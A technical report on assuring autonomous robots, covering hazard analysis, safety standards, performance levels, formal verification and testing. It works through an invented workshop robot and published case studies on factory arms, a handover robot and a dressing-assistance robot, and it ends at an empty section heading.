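# Assuring autonomous robots: risk analysis, standards and formal verification at different levels of autonomy and harm

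## Autonomy, harm and the ways to argue that a robot is safe

Robot assurance means showing that a robot is safe enough for a particular use, ideally before anyone goes near it. The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. This definition covers both a welding arm bolted to a factory floor and a humanoid that walks through a warehouse. The four main sources of evidence that a robot is safe are a structured search for hazards, compliance with an engineering standard, mathematical proof, and testing followed by experience in use. How much of each a robot needs depends largely on how much it does without a person and how badly it could hurt someone.

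In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop with 30 participants, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of autonomous systems, including robots that make their own decisions, as unresolved. They add that much current practice mirrors methods for ordinary computer-controlled machinery.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for people who draft standards (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving within reach of a worker. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, which depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and how likely people are to avoid or limit the harm. A fence around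 a robot arm lowers the risk by keeping people out of reach, which makes harm less likely but not less severe.

The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values and on what designers can achieve at reasonable cost. "Safe" therefore means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The word "recognised" is important because designers do not design guards against hazards that nobody has thought of.

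The guide also says designers should first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine, then add guards and protective devices if they cannot, and leave warnings and instructions for last, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. Employers can train staff and make them wear protective equipment, but a family at home has no such training or equipment, so the same machine may need stronger built-in protection there.

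### Levels of autonomy

ISO's vocabulary defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Read literally, this includes a kettle that switches itself off. The *Body of Knowledge definitions* from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy class the kettle as automatic and reserve "autonomous" for decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that need some understanding of the situation, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. The centre expects the term to fit best where the environment is open, there are many options and the situation is uncertain.

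*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides autonomy into seven levels, adapted from the six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering association, publishes for road vehicles.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Nothing on its own | Performs every task |
| Low autonomy | Completes straightforward tasks alone | Does not stand ready to take over |
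| Assistance | Helps with the operation | Keeps some control, or stands ready to take it back at any time |
| Partial autonomy | Takes full control | Watches and stands ready to intervene at once |
| Conditional autonomy | Takes full control during specified tasks | May look away, but must respond to a request |
| High autonomy | Performs all planned functions in certain circumstances, such as one area | May leave the machine alone |
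| Full autonomy | Performs all its intended tasks | Need not intervene at any time |

The "low" level is their own addition. It breaks the pattern because a machine at this level works with nobody ready to intervene, while the next two levels require somebody to be ready. Machines at this level, including many factory robots, rank low because their tasks are simple.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish a machine's level of autonomy from its scope, which is how much of its functionality it handles autonomously. A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids the furniture needs no supervision. A more sophisticated model that also schedules its cleaning around the household needs none either, but its scope is wider. Designers often narrow the scope to raise the level of autonomy, limiting the job to what the machine can do alone.

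No scale is generally accepted. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, warns that levels written for one setting may not map clearly onto another, and advises authors to name the scale they use. From here on, this report uses the names in the table above.

### Four kinds of evidence, on one invented robot

An arm on a wheeled base might carry metal parts between benches in a workshop. The draft of the revised robotics vocabulary, from ISO (2025), calls this machine a mobile manipulator and defines a zone as an area designated for a particular purpose. A laser scanner on the base covers a zone that extends one metre beyond the arm's furthest reach. When a person enters the zone, the scanner sends a message to the controller, which must stop both the base and the arm.

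**Hazard analysis** is a structured search, usually by a team of people, for ways the system could cause harm. The team writes its findings as a table, and one row for the invented robot might read:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Worst credible harm | Exposure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves while a person is within reach | Worker walks in to fetch a dropped part | Crushed hand, serious head injury | About 50 entries a day | Stop all motion when a person enters the zone; restart only after the person leaves and acknowledges a notice |

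Real tables look much like this. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) analyses a shared welding cell where the measures include a monitored stop of the robot and a restart once the operator has left and acknowledged a notification. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) describes a cell at a UK company where an earlier analysis led to a range finder and a light barrier, either of which triggers an emergency stop if a person comes too close while the machines are active. A finished table supports the claim that the team has a measure against every hazard it found, but it does not show that the team found every hazard.

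**Compliance with a standard** turns the last cell of that row into an engineering requirement. The stop becomes a safety function, meant to keep risk acceptable, and the standard assigns it an integrity level, a grade for how reliably it must work. According to the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland (2021), ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, lists hazards and derives from them a required performance level for each safety function. The general standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. If the invented robot's stop needs SIL 2, the whole chain of scanner, message link, controller and brakes must reach that grade. Compliance supports the claim that the design meets requirements that specialists have agreed for machines of this type. The grade covers only the stop's reliability, so somebody still has to establish that one metre is far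 enough.

**Formal verification** is mathematical proof, often by computer, that a model or program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Model checking explores every reachable state of a model and returns a counterexample when a property fails. Theorem proving works by logical deduction and can cover infinitely many states and continuous motion, but Fisher and colleagues rate it the hardest of the methods to learn, and a failed proof does not automatically produce a counterexample. Both methods support claims about every behaviour of the model, but neither can show whether engineers chose the right property. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification ("Am I building the product right?") and validation ("Am I building the right product?").

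**Testing and operating experience** show what happened in the trials and, with enough trials, support an estimate of how often the robot will fail in similar conditions. Engineers can run many of the trials in simulation. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who reproduced 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a crude simulation. That is encouraging, but these bugs were already known, and finding new ones is harder.

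### Checking the stop on a small model

The specification for the invented robot is that it is stopped whenever a person is near. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, this is written □(near → stopped), where □ means "in every reachable state".

The model uses three facts: whether the person is away or near, whether the controller has the zone recorded as clear or occupied, and whether the robot is moving or stopped. Four of the eight possible combinations matter.

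| State | Person | Controller's record | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Away | Clear | Moving |
| B | Near | Occupied | Stopped |
| C | Away | Occupied | Stopped, awaiting acknowledgement |
| D | Near | Clear | Moving |

In the first version of the model, every message arrives. The model starts in A. In a single step, a person enters, the message reaches the controller and the robot stops, which moves the model to B. When the person leaves, the model moves to C, and the acknowledgement returns it to A. If a person walks back in before the acknowledgement, the model returns to B. The model checker explores all three states, finds that a person is near the robot only in B, where the robot is stopped, and reports that the property holds.

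An engineer then changes the model so that the link can lose a message. The checker now returns a counterexample with two states. In state A, the robot is moving and the zone is clear. A person then enters and the scanner's message is lost, which takes the model to state D, where a person is near but the record still reads clear and the robot is still moving.

Tests could easily have missed this. If the link loses one message in 10,000, 200 trial entries have about a 2% chance of showing the fault. At 50 entries a day, the fault would occur in the workshop about once in 200 working days.

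One way to repair the fault in the counterexample is to have the scanner send "clear" ten times a second while the zone is empty, and have the controller stop the robot whenever 0.2 seconds pass without that message. A broken link then stops the robot just as a person in the zone would, and D can no longer be reached. The timer is a simple run-time monitor, software that checks a property while the robot works and acts if that property is violated. Fisher and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot protect a property that must never fail, because it reacts only after the failure. The timer helps here because it checks the messages, which stop before the robot touches a person.

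Researchers have built models close to this one. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) represents a worker, a robot and a laser-scanner zone as small automata (diagrams of states and the steps between them) and searches them for unsafe behaviour. The modelled worker can press a button that starts the robot in a safety override mode. Such a button would give the invented robot a new route to D. *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) follows the same cycle of checking, repairing and rechecking, and keeps its model discrete so that the check remains decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle it.

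A model of four states has no distances, so showing that the zone is large enough requires another method, such as theorem proving. If a person walks at up to *v* metres per second, the controller takes up to *τ* seconds to react, and the arm takes up to *T* seconds to stop, the person covers at most *v*(*τ* + *T*) metres before the arm stops. If the zone extends further than that, the person cannot touch a moving arm, and the proof holds for every speed and delay within the limits. With *v* = 1.6, *τ* = 0.2 and *T* = 0.4, the distance is 0.96 metres, just inside the one-metre zone.

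### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. (Fisher and colleagues use the wider term "assurance case", which can also cover concerns such as security.) The environment is often specified as an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, speeds and weather. For the invented robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe when carrying parts of up to five kilograms among trained staff on a dry workshop floor.

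That claim depends on a narrower one, that no moving part of the robot strikes a person. The hazard table shows why this matters. The model check supports the narrower claim, provided that the robot always stops when the link goes silent. Tests on the real controller support that assumption, and the SIL 2 assessment supports the claim that the hardware will carry out the stop reliably enough. The distance proof assumes a braking time of no more than 0.4 seconds, so somebody must measure it. Each piece of evidence depends on an assumption, and the safety case has to show what supports that assumption.

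Authors often draw the safety argument as a tree, in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation, with claims at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. A reviewer can then look for claims that lack evidence, but the tree doesn't show whether any claims have been left out.

### How each method can fail

Suppose that the invented robot holds parts with a suction gripper, and that its emergency stop cuts power to the pump. A worker steps into the zone while the arm is holding a casting at chest height. The emergency stop halts the arm and the pump, so the gripper drops the casting on the worker's foot. The hazard table did not include this hazard. The stop met its integrity level, and the robot's own motion satisfied the property that motion stops when a person is near. ISO/IEC caution against remedies like this, which lower one risk but create another.

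A better team might have found the gripper hazard, but more diligence is not always enough. Fisher and colleagues write that certification often assumes that the set of hazards is finite, that people can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. These assumptions come close to holding for one robot in a workshop, but not for a robot in a home or on a street. They are weaker still when the robot has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers, and even weaker if that component keeps learning in use.

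Standards can fail to cover robots that fall between their categories, as the invented robot does. For years the United States had one standard for fixed robot arms, R15.06, and another for automated guided vehicles, B56.5. Neither fully addressed an arm on a mobile base, according to the International Federation of Robotics article *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. *Mobile Robot Safety Standard Published*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, reports that R15.06 did not consider such arms at all. The distance proof shows what can be missed, because it treats the base as stationary. If the base is rolling towards the worker at one metre per second, it travels 0.2 metres during the reaction time and another 0.2 metres while braking evenly to a stop. The required distance rises from 0.96 to 1.36 metres, so the one-metre zone is too small.

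The American standards bodies have since filled that gap with a new standard, R15.08. Its first part (ANSI/A3, 2020) requires the manufacturer to document the operating environment for which the robot is acceptable; ANSI/A3 reaffirmed it in 2026 without technical change. The second part (ANSI/A3, 2023) covers whole systems and applications, including "Type C" robots, which are mobile platforms with an arm. ISO (2026) has also produced a new draft of the truck standard, ISO 3691-4. Even so, the first builders of a new kind of robot have to work without a standard written for it.

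A proof about a model remains true when the real robot differs from the model, but it no longer describes that robot. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model and the real world the reality gap, and regards the operating environment as arguably the largest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems. On the invented robot, worn brakes or a heavier part might increase the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. A person would then cover 1.28 metres before the arm stops, even with the base at rest.

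Stopping time is easy to leave out of a safety analysis. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* leaves open whether its robot stops at once or needs time. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) focuses on the delay. Its rule is that a person must not be able to touch the robot unless it stands still, and its simulated cell includes both the sensor delay and the stopping time. Measuring real stops also helps, but only up to a point. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people walked into a high-risk zone 20 times in each of two tests. The average stop took less than 85.8 milliseconds, the calculated worst-case time to a collision, and the paper concludes that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time. An average cannot support that conclusion, because an individual stop could still be too slow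 to prevent a collision.

### Eight robots, placed by autonomy and harm

Fisher and colleagues classified seven systems by autonomy and potential harm. Two of these, driverless trains and self-driving cars, show why the surroundings matter as well. They expected both to reach full autonomy and rated the train's potential harm higher, yet the driverless underground in Nürnberg had run for over a decade without an accident by the time they wrote. Driverless trains generally use dedicated routes with barriers that keep people off the track, whereas cars have no such protection.

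The table below therefore has a column for surroundings. Each row covers many designs, and the harm column gives the worst credible outcome, regardless of its likelihood. The placement of each row is a judgement, and another assessor could reasonably move several rows by a level or more.

| Robot or vehicle | Autonomy level | Worst credible harm | How controlled the surroundings are |
|---|---|---|---|
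| Factory arm beside workers | Low | Crushing injury; death with a large arm | High: known cell, trained staff |
| Robot that helps people dress | Partial | Joint injury, or a fall by a frail person | Medium: care room or home, user in constant contact |
| Surgical robot under a surgeon's control | None to assistance | Death of the patient | High: staffed operating theatre, though every patient differs |
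| Inspection robot in a nuclear plant | Conditional | Damage to plant that leads to a radioactive release | High: restricted access, few people |
| Small drone | Partial to high | Death on the ground, or collision with a crewed aircraft | Low to medium: depends on the flight and on airspace rules |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Assistance if a pilot follows the advice; high if the autopilot does | Mid-air collision with many deaths | Medium: regulated airspace, other aircraft manoeuvre independently |
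| Driverless car on public roads | High | Several deaths | Low: open roads, untrained public |
| Humanoid robot that runs on learned models | Partial to conditional | Serious injury or death from a fall or a blow | High in a fenced factory area, low in a home |

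## A factory robot arm beside workers

A factory arm that shares a bench with workers repeats a task that engineers set in advance. Because the task and surroundings change little, the evidence that the arm is safe comes mainly from risk assessment and compliance with standards. Researchers have also applied formal verification to such arms.

### From risk assessment to the robot standards

ISO 12100 (2010), the general standard on machinery safety, sets out the steps for assessing and reducing risk. The team first defines the machine's limits, which cover what it does, who uses it, how much space it needs and how long its parts last. It then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults, and considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For each hazard, the team estimates the risk and decides whether it is low enough. If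 not, the team reduces it in the same order as Guide 51, with warnings last, and then repeats the assessment.

ISO 10218 applies this process to industrial robots. Part 1 is for the manufacturer of the arm, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working cell with a gripper, a workpiece, sensors and fences. ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in 2025. The new edition spells out requirements for safety functions that were implicit in the old one, sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, and covers cybersecurity where an intruder could affect safety.

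It also includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the four safety modes that the older documents recommended. In a monitored stop, the robot stays powered but stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the operator moves the arm by hand. The third mode adjusts the robot's speed to its distance from the person, and the fourth limits the force of any contact. The 2025 edition no longer counts the monitored stop as collaboration, because nobody works beside a moving robot in that mode.

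The new edition also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". Even a light, padded arm may be dangerous when it holds a blade, so the integrator has to assess the whole application.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function from performance level (PL) a to e. The required level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often, and whether they could avoid the harm. If an arm could break a worker's fingers and the worker reaches into its space many times a shift, the safety function needs PL d if the arm moves slowly enough to dodge, or PL e if the worker could not dodge it.

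Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. The last column converts the range into years for a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 2.5 to 25 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 25 to 83 |
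| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 83 to 250 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 250 to 2,500 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 2,500 to 25,000 |

PL d covers the same range as SIL 2, the grade in the workshop example. At the weak end of PL d, each cell would have about one failure in 250 years, so a company with 1,000 such cells should expect about four a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at the time. The hourly figure covers random hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 deals with software mistakes separately, through requirements on how engineers develop and test the code.

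### Limiting force and keeping distance

Power and force limiting lets the arm touch people but keeps the force and pressure of contact below limits for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 set these limits near the onset of pain, well below the level that causes serious injury. For a hand trapped between the robot and a fixed surface, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. A brief blow to a hand that is free to move away may reach twice that. Pressure has its own limits because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge than through a flat pad. Integrators must keep the robot away from the face and skull wherever reasonably possible. To stay within the force and pressure limits, the arm has to move slowly and carry little, which rules out many factory tasks.

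Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm move faster but requires it to stop before a person can reach it. The protective separation distance *S* is the smallest gap at which this still works. It adds two allowances, *C* and *Z*, to the distances in the earlier workshop example:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ is the system's reaction time and *T*ₛ is the robot's stopping time. *B* is the distance the robot travels while stopping. *C* is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The inputs below are illustrative.

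| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | Measured | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | Depends on the sensor | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainties | Depends on the sensor and robot | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.19** |

More than half of the required distance comes from the person's own walking, so a shorter stopping time reduces it considerably. If the robot slows from 1 metre per second to 0.25 and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds and covers about 0.01 metres while braking. The required distance then falls to about 0.61 metres. A controller can therefore let people come closer by slowing the arm as they approach. The calculation assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, a normal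 walking pace, so someone who runs or trips towards the arm could reach it before it stops.

### Who gets hurt, and when

Deaths from industrial robots are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83%. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were doing maintenance on a robot at the time. The count depends on a keyword search, so it omits any death whose record did not mention a robot. It also gives no rate per robot or per hour of exposure.

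*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined severe injuries that employers reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2015 and 2022. It found 54 accidents involving stationary robots, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, repair or adjustment. Gleirscher and colleagues write that in the 1980s operators programmed robots from inside the cage with the power on and were often trapped or struck. Remote programming helped reduce such accidents from the late 1990s.

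Two cases show how people end up inside a guard. In 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, after he apparently climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened. In 2016, at a car-parts factory in Alabama, a conveyor stopped and four workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. According to the US Department of Labor, the robot restarted and crushed one of them. In both cases the robot's ordinary task was well defined, but the people were doing something else. A risk assessment that covers only production would leave out the work during which many of these deaths occurred.

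### Automating the search for hazards

A team that fills in a hazard table by hand can easily overlook an unusual order of events. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) notes that methods based on diagrams and guide words still rely on human reasoning for the core of the analysis. It names SAFER-HRC, by Mehrnoosh Askarpour and colleagues, as the main attempt to use formal verification to automate the search for hazards in industrial work.

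In SAFER-HRC, engineers describe the worker, the robot and the layout in TRIO, a logic for statements about time. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* explains that each action in the task has a condition for starting, a safety condition that must hold throughout, and a result. A program called Zot then searches for a sequence of actions that obeys the model's rules but ends in a hazardous situation. For example, the worker might reach back for a dropped screw after the robot has started its next movement. Engineers then choose a safety measure and search again, as with the small model of the workshop robot.

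The properties concern the operator's physical safety under ISO 10218-2. In *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler connected Zot to a 3D simulator so that safety engineers, few of whom like formal logic, could watch hazardous situations. Zot searches through the possible orders of events, while the simulator makes a hazard easier to judge.

Zot checks sequences only up to a fixed length, so it would miss a hazard that needs a longer one. The model of the worker matters even more. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) warns that formal analysis can prevent dangerous outcomes only if it includes a reasonably realistic account of human behaviour. If the modelled worker never climbs a fence, the search will not find an accident like Urada's.

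### Generating a controller and checking it

SAFER-HRC pauses the cell when an action breaks its safety condition. Gleirscher and colleagues wanted a controller that could choose a milder response and then resume work. They studied the UK company's cell mentioned earlier, where an operator passes workpieces to a fixed arm, which carries them to a spot welder. They focused on three hazards: the operator and robot using the bench together, the operator entering the guarded area, and the operator standing close to the active welder.

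They built a probabilistic model of the operator, the machines and the possible controllers. For each hazard, a controller could stop the robot, slow it, limit its force or let the operator guide it by hand. A search program looked for controllers with a good balance of risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator. A model checker tested them against formal properties, which required the controller to detect each hazard within a set number of steps, bring the cell to a safe state with at least a given probability, and let the work cycle finish afterwards.

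In the model, adding a safety controller raised the average probability of leaving a hazardous state without an accident from 87% to 97%. The controller made no difference in the most dangerous state, where the probability was 63% with or without it. The model's probabilities were set mainly to rank some situations as more dangerous than others, so the 97% figure is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how safe the real cell will be.

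In the model, safer controllers were less productive. With no controller, the cell scored 64 units of productivity and 291 of risk. The most productive controller scored 51 units of productivity and 68 of risk. Limiting force at the bench and stopping for the other two hazards gave about 45 units of productivity and 9 of risk, while stopping the cell at every hazard gave 37 units of productivity and no risk.

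Gleirscher and colleagues then translated a controller into code and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. In 100 tests, an operator reached across the bench and walked to the welder, pausing for different lengths of time along the way. The controller handled every hazard correctly. But the researchers had derived these tests from the model, which had only one operator, who must leave the bench before entering the cell. When they added a second operator, the controller responded to the person at the bench but did not detect the one beside the welder, and the welder stayed on.

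The model check could not have found this fault, because the model did not include the situation. Gleirscher and colleagues say that a fuller risk assessment would normally consider a second person, but that this process did not need to. Covid restrictions prevented them from testing the physical cell. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, later applied probabilistic model checking to an arm on a mobile base in a prototype cell.

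### A handover checked in three ways

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) planned physical trials from the start in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and gives a person a table leg during assembly. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

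The team's first probabilistic model predicted a success rate of almost 100%. In the first 100 simulations the rate was 80%, because the leg often slipped from the gripper, which the model did not allow for. The team then had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg only three times. Slipping was a real fault, but it happened too often in the simulation because some of the physical settings were default values.

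Ten volunteers then made ten attempts each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, missed the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand or leg three times. Webster and colleagues used these rates to adjust the simulation, which then gave a success rate of 87.8% over 500 runs. They also found a mistake in the formal model: each sensor could take repeated readings until one was correct, but the measured error rates applied to a whole handover. Correcting this lowered the model's success rate to 90.0%, and adding gripper failures and a software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

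The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tuned the simulation and the model to the same trials, but it does show that the team understood why handovers failed. The trials alone are enough to reject the 95% target, because 88 successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of roughly 80% to 93% if the attempts were independent.

The methods differed more on the other requirements. The table gives the probability calculated by the model checker and the number of tests passed out of those in which the situation arose.

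| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release the leg if the person is not ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never arose |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 92.5% | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | Never arose | 90 of 90 |

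Every simulation and trial had passed, and only the model checker revealed that BERT 2 could close its hand on someone, because the robot had no sensor for how close the person was. Only simulation exposed the crash, which occurred once in 500 runs when the motion-planning software failed to respond. The team then added this failure to the formal model, and it accounts for the 99.8%. Both simulation and trials showed the robot moving too fast when it reset, but the formal model did not represent speed. Simulation gave no evidence on the last requirement because the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot.

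### When a fixed task is enough

These studies partly support the claim that standards are enough when the task is fixed. Ordinary compliance work should have caught several of the faults. Webster and colleagues based their speed requirement on robot standards, and a few measurements of the reset would have revealed the breach. A careful risk assessment should also reveal that a robot with a closing hand cannot sense a nearby person, or that two people might use a cell. The crash is a better argument for additional methods, because it was rare and came from an interaction between pieces of software. But repeated simulation found that fault too, and the proof came later.

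For an ordinary arm in a known cell, formal verification is most useful when the controller has many modes or events can happen in many orders. The claim also depends on defining "task" broadly enough to include clearing jams, repairs and restarts.

The claim fails when the robot chooses its task at run time. An integrator can measure the stopping time with the heaviest planned part and check the contact pressure of its sharpest edge. If a planning program later has the arm pick up an unfamiliar tool, those measurements may no longer apply. Gleirscher (2019) argues in *Risk Structures* that engineers can fill in risk tables for autonomous robots at design time, but that the robot will have to reassess some of them continuously as it works. The standards' methods are also less adequate when a learned component detects people, because a rate of random hardware failures does not include errors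 such as a camera system mistaking a crouching worker for a box. Robots that must balance also need different standards, because cutting their power can make them fall on someone.

Farrell and colleagues describe a run-time monitor for a simulated warehouse in which robots sort, assemble and move parts. It checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits based on the standards for collaborative robots. Such a limit can apply to any task, provided that the robot's speed, load and stopping time stay within the values engineers used to set it. But it covers only distance, and a hot or sharp part that the robot throws or drops can injure a person well outside the limit.

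## A robot that helps people dress

A dressing robot pulls clothes onto a person who has trouble dressing alone. Engineers try to keep contact between factory robots and people rare or gentle, but a dressing robot has to pull cloth along someone's arm for as long as the task takes. At partial autonomy, somebody has to watch the robot and be ready to intervene at once. In a home, that person is often the user, who may be frail or forgetful and may have both hands inside the sleeves.

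Researchers in Bristol, Sheffield, York and Manchester have studied the same dressing task in a series of papers. They began with a table of hazards, turned it into requirements written in logic, and designed software that recalculates the risk while the robot works.

### Searching for hazards with guide words

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people put on jackets, shoes and surgical gowns. The user agrees to be helped. The robot then finds the garment, grasps it, positions it and guides it onto the body, and the user confirms that the job is done. The design required the robot to answer voice commands within one second, locate the user to within 5 millimetres and follow a limb through movements of up to 200 millimetres.

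The team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to analyse the robot's own errors. SHARD is based on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) traces to the 1960s. A HAZOP team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to a design and asks what each deviation would cause. SHARD has five guide words suited to computer systems. The right-hand column below applies them to an example step in which the robot starts to pull a sleeve up the user's arm.

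| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The action never happens | The user waits with one arm raised and tires |
| Commission | The action happens without a valid reason | The pull startles the user, who loses balance |
| Early | The action comes too soon | The hand is not yet through the cuff, and the cloth bends the fingers back |
| Late | The action comes too late | The user has begun to lower the arm, and the pull twists the shoulder |
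| Value | The action has the wrong size, direction or data | The robot pulls too hard and strains the joint |

The team rated each entry as no hazard, annoyance, low, medium or high. Annoyance means the user has to wait or gets distracted, medium means bruises or grazes, and high means a sprain, a strain or incapacity. The scale has no level for death, although a fall can kill a frail person. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues report 105 robot hazards, slightly more than the 100 combinations of five guide words and 20 steps.

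The researchers looked for the user's errors separately with STPA, a method for finding unsafe actions that can occur even when no component has failed. They divided the task into segments and asked what the user might do wrong in each, then added errors that could happen at any time. They found 41 more hazards this way. The serious ones mostly involved a user losing balance or getting tangled in the garment, someone blocking the robot's path or view, and sudden movements or changes of mind.

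In one of these hazards, "User obstructs path", the user leans or steps into the gripper's path, and the gripper hits them or drags the garment against them. The analysts recommended tracking the user's position, warning the user at a set boundary, providing an emergency stop, or combining these measures.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop could injure someone the robot is dressing or helping to balance. If the user stumbles with a sleeve around the elbow, a gripper that freezes can hold the arm in place while the rest of the body falls.

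### One requirement in three languages

By 2026 Hazel Taylor and colleagues had written 146 requirements in English from these hazards. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated them with NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). An engineer using FRET writes each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and the tool generates a temporal logic formula from it. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot. That expert and a FRET specialist checked every result.

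Here is one requirement at each stage, with the English paraphrased and the names shortened in the formula:

| Language | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | If the robot loses track of the user, it must stop moving |
| FRETISH | `Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped` |
| Temporal logic | `G((!lost & X lost) -> X stopped) & (lost -> stopped)` |

In the FRETISH version, "Upon" introduces the triggering event, "Robot" names the component responsible, "immediately" gives the timing, and "satisfy" introduces the required response. FRETISH also has optional fields for the mode in which the requirement applies and for a probability. The formula uses these symbols:

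| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `lost` | The robot has lost track of the user |
| `stopped` | The robot is not moving |
| `!` | Not |
| `&` | And |
| `->` | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| `X` | At the next time step |
| `G` | At every time step, like the □ in the workshop example |

The part that begins with `G` requires the robot to be stationary at any step where it has lost the user after tracking them at the previous step. The last part covers a robot that is not tracking the user when it starts, since there is no earlier step to compare.

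Suppose the robot loses the user at step 2, stops, and moves again at step 3 while it still cannot find them. This satisfies the formula because "upon" refers only to the moment when the robot loses the user, although a reader of the English sentence would probably assume that the robot stays still. To keep it still for as long as tracking is lost, engineers could replace "upon" with "whenever", which gives the simpler formula `G(lost -> stopped)`, or add another requirement that forbids the restart.

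### What the translation exposed

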